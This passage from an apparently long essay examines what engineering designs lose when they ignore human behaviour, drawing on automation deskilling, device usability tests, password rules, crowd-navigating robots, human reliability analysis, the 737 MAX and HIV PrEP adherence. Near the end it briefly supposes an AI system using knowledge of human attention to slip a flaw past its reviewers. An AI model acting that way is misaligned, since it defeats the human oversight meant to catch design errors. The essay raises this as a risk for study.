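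Fitts also cites a 1939 study that shows the trouble with tables of human constants. Forbes and Holmes found that people could recognise a 24-inch warning symbol at 800 feet or more when they could look for as long as they liked. When people were asked to drive along an unfamiliar road and call out each sign as soon as they saw it, they did so at 200 to 400 feet. At 60 miles per hour, 800 feet gives a driver about nine seconds' warning, and 200 to 400 feet gives between two and five. Both distances are sound measurements of human vision, but as with the road engineers' reaction times, the right one to use depends on what else the driver is doing.

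### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argues in *Ironies of Automation* that automating work because its operators are unreliable often makes the part left to them harder. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. The two most important are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

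Taking over manual control requires skill that people lose when they do not use it. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and cannot easily tell whether the swings on the dials come from the fault or from clumsy corrections. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

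The operator also has to work out what is wrong. That takes knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people learn mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens, and recall well if they use it often. It also takes an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge points out that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to intervene at once in an automated plant has no time to do this.

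Monitoring automated equipment is also hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also calls it an impossible task for an operator to check decisions that a computer makes faster, and from more information, than any person could.

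The automated systems that fail least often may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them time on a realistic simulator. Where a plant can shut down safely and cheaply, she would have it do so automatically. If a process can fail within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists, she thinks nobody should build it unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. So not every automated system needs a practised operator. An aircraft in flight needs one because it cannot simply stop, but a lift can stop and wait for an engineer.

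A human-blind designer would automate normal running, leave rare emergencies to a person, and predict that person's performance from data on operators who controlled the plant by hand every day. Those data would no longer be accurate once the plant was automated, because the operators would get less practice. (The next section covers how engineers estimate such performance and what went wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.) The designer would also be surprised by the plant Bainbridge mentions where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

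*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of her paper, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Until recently, few studies had measured the loss of skill in people doing their ordinary work. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured it at four medical centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the video from inside the bowel. According to The Decoder, the researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the system, some before its introduction and some after.

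Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the central estimate is right, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every thousand patients they examined without the AI.

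The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients aged 60 or over had far higher odds of having an adenoma found, for example, so a modest shift in who came for examination could matter, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the system. The mechanism may differ from the one Bainbridge describes, because these doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout and so stayed in practice with their hands. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark a suspicious spot.

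Trials have repeatedly found that such systems help doctors detect more adenomas while they are switched on. Whether a clinic gains overall depends on how often its doctors work without one. If the detection rate rose six percentage points above its original level with the system and fell six points below it without the system, a clinic that used it for half of its examinations would gain nothing. A designer with no knowledge of people would calculate the benefit by assuming that doctors' unaided detection rate stays at 28.4%.

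### Testing medical devices with their users

Makers of medical devices have to look for this kind of response before they sell a device. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects, and the international standard IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) specifies a similar process. Both use the term "use error" for a user's action, or lack of action, that leads to a result the designer did not intend. The term avoids blame, and the standard distinguishes it from "abnormal use", such as deliberately ignoring a safety rule.

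The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, for what, and where. An infusion pump may go to an intensive care nurse on a quiet ward or to an elderly husband in a dim bedroom, and the manufacturer has to treat them as different users in different places. It then lists each user's tasks and marks as critical any that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or left out. Designers use complaints about similar devices, expert reviews and small trials of early versions to find likely errors and change the design.

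Finally, the manufacturer tests the finished device. People who resemble the real users perform the critical tasks in realistic conditions, with the training and instructions that real users would get and no help from the tester. The tester records errors, near misses and difficulties, then asks the participants what they were thinking. If the errors could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should change the device and test it again. The FDA prefers design changes to warning labels or more training, since users can forget either.

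Defibrillators show why this last step matters. When a heart is quivering uselessly, a paramedic should deliver a shock at once. A heart that is beating too fast but regularly needs a shock timed to the beat, because a shock at the wrong instant can cause the quivering it is meant to prevent. The paramedic therefore presses a button to select a synchronised mode. Many defibrillators return to the unsynchronised mode after every shock, because if the first shock sends the heart into cardiac arrest, a device still in synchronised mode would have no regular beats to time a second shock to and would never fire.

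Fairbanks, Caplan and colleagues (2007), in *Usability Study of Two Common Defibrillators Reveals Hazards*, asked 14 paramedics to treat simulated patients with two models already in use. Half of the paramedics gave an unsynchronised shock to a patient with a fast, regular heartbeat on at least one of the models, apparently without realising it. The devices were working as their makers intended, so no electrical test could have found the hazard, which appeared only when someone who had just selected synchronised mode assumed it was still on.

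A designer who knew nothing about people could have written the same specification, with a sound medical argument for it. If the device stayed in synchronised mode instead, a paramedic treating a patient in cardiac arrest might not know why it would not fire. The better choice depends on which of the two mistakes paramedics make more often, how quickly they notice them, and whether a louder warning would help.

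Even good tests miss some of the errors users make. The FDA suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten makes a certain error, the chance that a group of 15 will include someone who makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If one user in a hundred makes it, the chance is about 14%. If testing misses that rarer error and the device sells in the hundreds of thousands, thousands of users would make it.

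User testing could supply some of the knowledge that a human-blind model lacks. The model could propose a device, people could try it, and engineers could send back a list of errors. But someone still has to choose the tasks and imagine the bedroom, and a tester who leaves out the second shock will never see the defibrillator's problem. If developers trained the model on the errors, it would also gain some knowledge of people, which after a few thousand rounds of testing might include a good deal about where human attention fails.

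### Passwords that satisfy the rules

Designers of security systems have often overlooked how people respond to password rules. For many years, organisations imposed composition rules, which required passwords to mix capitals, digits and symbols, and made everyone choose a new password every few months.

The arithmetic behind password composition rules is correct. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters (26⁸), and about 6.1 quadrillion if all 94 characters on a standard keyboard are allowed (94⁸). An attacker trying every combination would need about 29,000 times as many guesses. There is also a simple argument for forced changes. If a user replaces a password every 90 days and an attacker steals it at a random moment, it works for only 45 more days on average.

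Both calculations assume that people choose passwords at random. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a person who wanted to use "password". If they have to include a capital and a digit, they will probably choose "Password1", and if they also need a symbol, they will probably add an exclamation mark. Attackers know these habits and try such passwords early. NIST reports that analyses of stolen password databases found the benefit of composition rules to be smaller than people first thought, while the burden on users was severe.

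The best evidence on forced password changes comes from *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). Zhang, Monrose and Reiter obtained the password histories of more than 7,000 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months. They cracked earlier passwords and tried to predict later ones from common alterations, such as raising a digit by one or moving a symbol to the other end. Knowing an old password, they could guess a later one within five attempts for about 17% of the accounts, and within seconds for about 41% if they had a copy of the encrypted password file and no limit on guesses. An attacker who knew an old password could therefore often get back in on the day of the forced change.

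This shows that forced changes protect less than the arithmetic implies. The claim that they make accounts less safe than leaving passwords alone also depends on people choosing weaker passwords. Slashdot's *NIST Proposes Barring Some of the Most Nonsensical Password Rules* argues that people do this when they know they will soon need another password, because a weaker one is easier to remember. That is plausible but harder to measure, since the strength of the password they would otherwise have chosen is unknown. The comparison is clearer for composition rules. Length adds more strength for the same effort of memory, and a short list of banned passwords stops "Password1!" directly.

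Bill Burr, who wrote NIST's original password advice in 2003, told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had wanted to study real passwords, but NIST's computer administrators would not let him see theirs. NIST's 2017 guidelines said that services should not require particular types of characters or periodic password changes. In *If your organisation still requires users to change passwords periodically*, jpluimers (2025) notes that the August 2024 draft changed "should not" to "shall not". Enzoic's *NIST 800-63B Rev 4* dates the final revision to August 2025. Services must still require a new password when there is evidence that someone has stolen the old one.

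A human-blind designer would have given advice close to Burr's, and for the same reason. Without evidence of how people choose passwords, it is natural to maximise the number of possible ones. But the designer could also have avoided the problem by having a computer generate and store a long random password. Nobody then has to choose or remember anything, and the simple arithmetic is right again. NIST lists machine-generated passwords among the measures that work better than complexity rules. A human-blind model may do well to look for designs that take people out of the steps they would disturb, provided that this does not leave them the impossible jobs that Bainbridge described.

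### The robot that freezes in a crowd

A robot crossing a busy station concourse has to account for the people there. The usual way to plan its route was to predict where each pedestrian would go, treat those predictions as moving obstacles, and search for a path to the goal that avoided them all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) showed that beyond a certain crowd density, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes long, unnecessary detours. The paper called this the freezing robot problem.

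Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect predictions of where people will walk would not stop a robot getting stuck in a crowd. Other researchers had blamed poor predictions. Nobody knows exactly where a pedestrian will be in five seconds, so the region a robot has to avoid grows the further ahead it looks, until the regions for a dozen people cover the floor. Earlier remedies made the predictions more precise or simply capped their uncertainty. But suppose four people walk abreast towards a robot down a corridor 3.5 m wide. Each takes up half a metre, which leaves 1.5 m, or five gaps of 30 cm if they are evenly spaced. A robot 60 cm wide fits through none of them, however precisely it knows where the four will walk. There is plenty of room in total, though, and the robot can pass if the people in the middle move over a little, as people do for each other all the time.

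Their fix was to plan for everyone at once. The planner gives each pedestrian, and the robot, a probability distribution over possible paths, based on how each has moved so far and where each seems to be heading. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical tool for assigning probabilities to whole curves. It then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for each pair of walkers at each moment. In essence the factor is

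1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets how close they must be before they react, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.9, the factor is 0.1 when the two would be in the same spot, about 0.45 when they are a distance h apart, and almost 1 at three times that distance. Combinations in which people collide therefore become very unlikely, and those in which everyone shifts a little become likely. The planner looks for the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own part of it.

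Trautman and Krause tested the method on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, and compared its routes with those the pedestrians took. It did about as well as the pedestrians or better. In one experiment, a planner that only capped the uncertainty became highly overcautious, while theirs got through. But people in a recording cannot react to the robot, so the test could not show whether people would make way for it.

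*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs of a robot through a busy university cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, an improved planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as human operators steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the improved one. A widely used simpler planner, which only reacted to what was nearby, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

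A designer with no knowledge of people would most likely have produced the planner that freezes, because it never counts on anyone to get out of the way and so looks like the responsible choice. But in the cafeteria, the planner without cooperation was also the more dangerous one, since a robot that stops in a stream of students becomes an obstacle.

One newer planner, *Frozone* (2020), predicts where pedestrians are about to close in, marks the area where the robot would get stuck or be in the way, and steers around it early. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Their group had developed the method by having many simulated robots learn to avoid one another, and it worked well enough around people to outperform earlier planners in simulation and in real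 tests.

That result helps the case for human-blind models, because the robots learned to give and take without any data about people. A system can work out some of what pedestrians do from only the assumptions that other agents have places to go and prefer not to collide. But once it can predict that people will step aside, it has acquired a rudimentary human model, and a developer who wanted to keep predictions about people out of the system would have to decide whether this one counts.

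People do not respond to robots quite as other robots do. If a planner overestimates how readily people will move, it will drive the robot at someone looking at a phone. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) measures both how often the robot gets stuck and how often it disturbs people at close range from the front, because a robot can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

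People also learn what a robot will do. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that was used in a Japanese shopping centre and politely stopped when someone stood in its way. Groups of children discovered this and blocked it on purpose, and some hit it. The researchers had to model when children were likely to gather and misbehave, and programmed the robot to move towards adults when that seemed about to happen.

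## Human error in safety calculations

Nuclear accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers instead calculate their probability from the failure rates of everything that would have to go wrong, including the people who run and maintain the plant. They call the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions a human error probability, and they call estimating it human reliability analysis. The results go into the safety case, the documented argument that a plant or an aircraft is safe enough to operate.

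### People in the fault tree

Engineers combine the failures in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the outcome they want to prevent and works back to its possible causes. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when all of them are small. If several failures have to happen together, they multiply the probabilities.

Suppose a backup cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job. Each pump fails to start 3 times in 1,000, so if the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009. Water reaches the pumps through a valve that technicians close for maintenance and forget to reopen one time in a hundred. Two people then check the valve, and each misses a closed valve one time in a hundred. If the checks are independent, the chance that the valve is left closed and both people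 miss it is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001. The system therefore fails about once in 100,000 demands, about nine times in ten because of the pumps.

An engineer who left out the technicians and checkers would get 0.000009 instead of 0.00001, and might conclude that people hardly matter here. That conclusion depends on the two checks being independent, which they may not be.

### From a task to a probability

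The best-known method for estimating the probability of human error is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and draws them as a tree that branches wherever a step can succeed or fail. The handbook gives a nominal probability of error for each kind of step. The analyst adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and raises it where one mistake makes the next more likely. The analyst then combines the branches to get the probability that the whole job fails, and enters it in the fault tree alongside the failure rates of equipment such as pumps.

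Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a quicker method called SPAR-H. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply it. The method treats an operator's response to a problem as a diagnosis followed by an action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including the decision to act, and has a nominal error probability of 0.01. Action covers pressing the buttons and has a nominal error probability of 0.001. To find the probability that either goes wrong, an analyst adds the two and subtracts their product, which gives 0.01099.

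The analyst then rates eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, training, written procedures, the design of the controls and displays, the operator's fitness for duty, and the way the plant organises work. Each rating has a multiplier. For a diagnosis, high stress multiplies the error probability by 2, a highly complex situation by 5, and misleading instruments by 50. If all three apply, the product is 500, and 0.01 × 500 = 5, which cannot be a probability. When several bad conditions coincide like this, analysts use an adjusted formula:

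HEP = (NHEP × PSF) / (NHEP × (PSF − 1) + 1)

Here HEP is the human error probability, NHEP is its nominal value, and PSF is the product of the multipliers for the conditions, which the method calls performance-shaping factors. In this example the formula gives 5 / (0.01 × 499 + 1), or about 0.83, so the operator would probably get the diagnosis wrong. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* describes the adjustment as a way to reduce double counting, because the factors overlap. For example, a complex problem takes longer to think through, and Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to penalise the operator for both complexity and lack of time when one causes the other.

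They also set a floor of 0.00001 for any single error probability, and justify it by the risk of a heart attack. A man in his forties has roughly a one in a million chance of dying of one in any given hour, so an analyst who claims that an operator will make a mistake only once in a million times is ignoring the chance that the operator will collapse.

A human-blind model could do this arithmetic and look up the nominal values and multipliers as human constants. Choosing the ratings is harder. To rate the time available, the analyst has to estimate how long an average operator would need to gather the readings, interpret them, consult colleagues and decide. To rate stress, the analyst has to judge whether the situation goes beyond the operators' experience or training. Each rating is a prediction about how someone will think, and it changes with the design of the plant.

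### When one mistake leads to another

Two checkers are dependent if a miss by the first makes a miss by the second more likely. The second may trust the first and only glance at the valve, or the same badly placed label may mislead both. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the second checker's chance of failing if the first has failed. In the table, k is the second checker's chance of missing the fault when working alone, here 0.01.

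| Dependence | Second checker's chance of a miss after the first has missed | With k = 0.01 | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With high dependence, the two checkers together miss the fault fifty times as often as independent checkers would. In the cooling system, the closed valve's contribution rises from 0.000001 to about 0.00005, and the system fails about six times in 100,000 demands. Most of those failures now come from the valve, so spending money on better pumps would prevent few of them. A third checker who also trusted the first two would add little.

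Whaley and colleagues think that dependence between errors comes from a shared mindset. It is likely when the checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts the operator, and has no form to fill in. They think it is the exception for larger tasks separated in time, because a new alarm or a different reading can correct a mistaken idea. Analysts therefore have to decide whether a particular crew would keep to its first explanation of what went wrong.

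*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes each THERP dependency equation as a weighted average of independence and certain failure, with certain failure weighted at 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for these weights and recommended that others revise them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

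Yang and Park estimated the weights from the errors of students starting up a reactor on a simplified simulator. In the eight pairs of actions they list, the weight ranged from about 20% to 100%. Only one or two participants failed at both actions in each pair, so the individual estimates are very uncertain, and they call the analysis preliminary. They also found that dependence was weaker when the two actions were in different areas of the display, which suggests that designers can reduce it by separating the actions on the display.

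The NRC has since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents the version for assessing events at plants. An IDHEAS analyst asks which mental process would fail: detecting the signs, understanding them, deciding what to do, carrying it out, or coordinating with another team. The analyst separately calculates the chance that the crew will run out of time.

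Analysts using older methods judged the dependence between two tasks by what the tasks had in common, such as the same crew or room. According to the NRC, the new model identifies how failure at the first task changes the context of later ones, and which mental processes that change affects. Analysts now have to explain why an operator would fail twice, which should make their estimates easier to challenge. The new model also requires more knowledge of psychology than THERP's tables did, so the field has moved away from calculations that an AI without knowledge of people could take over.

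### The pilots Boeing assumed

Aircraft makers have not usually had to estimate the probability of human error. When Boeing assessed the 737 MAX, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed it to assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure. One condition was that the design minimized crew errors. In a fault tree, assuming correct responses amounts to setting the pilots' error probability to zero.

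The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and they tended to push the aircraft's nose higher when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It acted when either of two sensors indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again if the sensor's reading was still high five seconds later.

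The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviewed how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the memorised emergency procedure. The FAA guidance used the word "immediate" without giving a time. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a typical reaction time of four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

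On these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", a category for failures that reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. The rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. The FAA's guidance allowed a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one had to be rarer than once in a billion and could not result from any single fault. A system that acted on one sensor was acceptable only if pilots could be relied on to correct it.

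Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the failure in a simulator, but only by moving the tail as MCAS would, with nothing else wrong. In service, the failure began with a false sensor reading. That reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns that an aircraft is about to stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the written assessment covered how pilots would respond to all of this at once.

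On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew had countered it each time until the last few. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that the tail was moving by itself, used two switches to cut off the electric motor that moved it, and landed safely.

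On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, but the tail was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

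Three crews had faced much the same failure and responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and the makers of all other US-certified airliners to redo any assessment that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, this time considering every alert the failure could produce. It asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators, develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It also asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require those systems. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human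 error with a particular aircraft design.

The MAX returned to service in late 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high. An FAA rule of August 2024 on system safety assessments requires aircraft to inform crews of unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and requires designers to minimise crew errors. It does not require them to estimate the probability of human error, and European guidance on the equivalent rule has long held that such estimates are not feasible. The European guidance lets a manufacturer treat the right response as certain if pilots can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them, but someone still has to predict whether both conditions hold.

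An AI that knew nothing about people could have helped Boeing with part of this. The alerts that a false sensor reading sets off depend on wiring and software, so the AI could have produced a full list of them, which Boeing's simulator tests lacked. Boeing would still have needed pilots in the simulator to find out how the alerts would affect a crew and to choose which ones to silence. Its engineers knew plenty about people and still left the alerts out of the tests, much as car engineers had tuned seat belts on a male dummy.

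### How far analysts agree

The main objection to human error probabilities is that different analysts produce different ones. A group of research organisations tested this at a full-scale control room simulator in Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, an NRC report published in 2014, summarises the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents, while 13 teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The analysts did not see the crews' results, and the staff who judged the crews did not see the predictions.

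In one accident scenario, a tube broke in a steam generator, the vessel where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water into steam. The crews had to identify the leaking generator and isolate it. All 14 crews did so in the basic version. In a harder version, the radiation readings that would normally have pointed to the leak also failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task.

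In another accident, the generators lost their water supply. The crews had to begin emergency cooling before the generators ran dry, and the procedure was to start when two of the three water levels fell below 12%. In the harder version, two of the gauges had failed and would never show a level below 12%. Only 3 of 10 crews started in time. Two of those started because the reactor pressure had risen, which was a separate reason for starting, and only one crew realised that the gauges were wrong. Most of the others were trying to restore the water supply, as the procedure required.

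Analysts' error probabilities for the same task varied widely from one method to another. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread at nearly a factor of a thousand. Some teams gave low error probabilities to the tasks that crews found hardest, often because they assumed that good written procedures would be enough to prevent mistakes. No method was consistently cautious, which matters because regulators sometimes use a supposedly cautious method to decide which risks they can ignore.

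The study also tested the dependence rules. All seven crews that started emergency cooling too late still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used THERP's equations and expected worse. Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least an even chance of failing again, and the chance of all seven recovering would have been under 1%. Moderate dependence is harder to rule out, since the chance of all seven recovering could then have been as high as about one in three. The crews probably recovered because the situation had changed. Once the generators were dry, the gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made it much easier to see that the gauges had failed.

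*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second study, at a training simulator in the United States, whose results were more favorable to human reliability analysis. Nine teams of analysts took part, including four pairs in which both teams used the same method. For most tasks, the estimates of the two teams in a pair were within about a factor of ten of each other. Most methods also ranked the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty. However, many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task, which all four simulator crews failed.

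Defenders reply that the order of the error probabilities matters more than their exact values, because the usual purpose is to decide what to fix first. They can also say that the experiments are too small to show which of the low estimates were wrong. The chance that 14 crews will all succeed at a task is 87% if its error probability is 0.01, and 99% if it is 0.001. The NRC (2025) still covers human reliability analysis in its handbook for assessing risk at nuclear plants, revised that December.

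This reply is only partly convincing. In the invented cooling system, a factor of ten either way would put the closed valve's contribution anywhere from 0.000005 to 0.0005, or from about half of the pumps' contribution to more than fifty times as much. An engineer could not be sure what to fix first. But leaving human error out would give the closed valve no weight at all, and assuming that people will respond correctly is the mistake Boeing made with the MAX.

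Both studies attribute much of the disagreement to analysts' judgements about what operators would notice and think, and very little to arithmetic. Liao and colleagues suggest that the American teams may have done better because they knew how American crews work and had visited the plant, watched a crew train and interviewed its instructors. A written description of the plant and its procedures, which is roughly what an AI without knowledge of people could use, helped less.

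### Language models as analysts and as operators

Researchers have begun to use language models for this judgement. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) addresses the shortage of data, which exists because few operators go through simulators and serious errors are rare. A language model generates the train of thought an operator might go through in a given situation, and this material is used to train WELLA, a model that estimates the operator's workload. An earlier system combined a language model with the NRC's collection of data on human error to produce nominal error probabilities. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao and Tong, 2026) uses several language models to simulate a whole team.

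Others have tried language models on hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could become dangerous. In a 2025 case study, Qi, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT analyse an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable to work alone, though with careful design and human involvement it could outperform human experts. Much of hazard analysis is technical, like tracing the alerts that follow from a faulty sensor, so a good result is weaker evidence that a model can predict what operators will do.

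The simulator studies suggest how to test that. Simulated crews should isolate the leaking generator every time when the instruments work and fail about half the time when the radiation readings are missing. When the two gauges fail, about seven crews in ten should start cooling too late, mostly because they are busy with something else. A model that only knew the procedures would probably start too late every time, since the gauges never reach the level the procedure specifies, and would miss the operator who stopped trusting them. But the Halden results have been public since 2014, and a language model may well have read them, so a fair test would need unpublished results from real crews handling new accident scenarios.

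Simulated data from a language model cannot replace data from those crews. If the model wrongly predicts that operators will check a suspicious gauge, every simulated operator will check it, and running a thousand simulations will make the estimate look precise without correcting it.

A model that passed such a test would be useful to a human-blind designer, which could submit a control room design and get back an error probability. But the model could also predict when a busy crew would overlook a false reading, and a system would need that same knowledge to get a flaw past its reviewers. Developers who built the model to support the designer would have a second system that is far from human-blind, and they would have to keep the two apart.

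## Whether patients take the treatment

Patients take most of their medicines at home, where nobody checks, and many miss doses or stop altogether. Adherence, the extent to which patients take a treatment as prescribed, depends partly on the drug's chemistry, because side effects put people off. It also depends on things that can't be learned from the molecule alone, such as how often a dose is due and who might see the bottle.

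### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is how well a treatment works when people use it as intended. Effectiveness is how well it works as people actually use it. A rough formula connects them:

effectiveness = efficacy × adherence

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in a town would catch a disease this year. A preventive pill has an efficacy of 90%, but only 30% of people take it. Those 300 people would have had 30 infections, and the pill prevents 27 of them, so its effectiveness across the town is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. An injection with an efficacy of 50% that everyone receives prevents 50 infections. The pill would prevent more infections than the injection only if more than about 56% of people took it.

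The formula assumes that each person takes either every dose or none. Patients often take only some of their doses, and the effect may not be proportional to the number they take. *PrEP* (pre-exposure prophylaxis) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. *High pre-exposure prophylaxis uptake and early adherence* cites modelling that put the efficacy of a daily PrEP pill for men who have sex with men at 96% with four pills a week and 99% with seven. If everyone took four pills a week, adherence would be 57% and effectiveness 96%. Adherence would also be 57% if 57% of people took every pill and the rest took none, but effectiveness would then be about 57%.

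People who take a treatment may also differ in risk from those who don't. Suppose half of the 1,000 take the 90% pill, and the other half run four times the risk. Without the pill, the takers would have had only 20 of the 100 infections, so it prevents 18, whereas the formula gives 45. People may also take more risks because they feel protected, for instance by giving up condoms. Researchers call this risk compensation.

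### The same pill in different trials

*Preexposure Chemoprophylaxis for HIV Prevention in Men Who Have Sex with Men* (Grant, Lama and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of iPrEx, a trial that randomly assigned 2,499 men and transgender women at 11 sites in six countries to a daily tablet combining two HIV drugs, emtricitabine and tenofovir, or to a placebo. Participants came in every four weeks for an HIV test, a pill count, condoms and counselling. During the trial, 36 people in the drug group and 64 in the placebo group caught HIV, a reduction of 44% (95% confidence interval 15% to 63%).

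Participants said they took about 95% of their pills, and counts of leftover pills gave similar figures. The researchers tested blood from part of the drug group with a method that could detect the drug for at least two weeks after the last dose. They found it in 22 of 43 uninfected participants (51%) and 3 of 34 who had caught HIV (9%). Even among uninfected participants whose records showed pill use on more than half of days, only 54% had any drug in their blood.

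Participants with detectable drug in their blood had a 92% lower risk of infection than those without, with a confidence interval of 40% to 99%. Multiplying 92% by the 51% who had detectable drug gives 47%, close to the 44% reduction that the trial measured. The simple formula works quite well here, which suggests that the people who took the pills had about the same underlying risk as those who didn't. Grant and colleagues also saw no sign of risk compensation. Participants reported fewer partners and more condom use after joining, but they did not know whether they were getting the real drug.

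The formula did worse in VOICE, a trial with 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015, *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women*). The women were assigned one of two kinds of drug tablet, a vaginal gel containing tenofovir, or a placebo tablet or gel, to use every day. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* explains that the two drug tablets differed in size and colour, so the researchers kept the assignments secret by having each woman in the tablet groups take two tablets a day, at least one of them a placebo.

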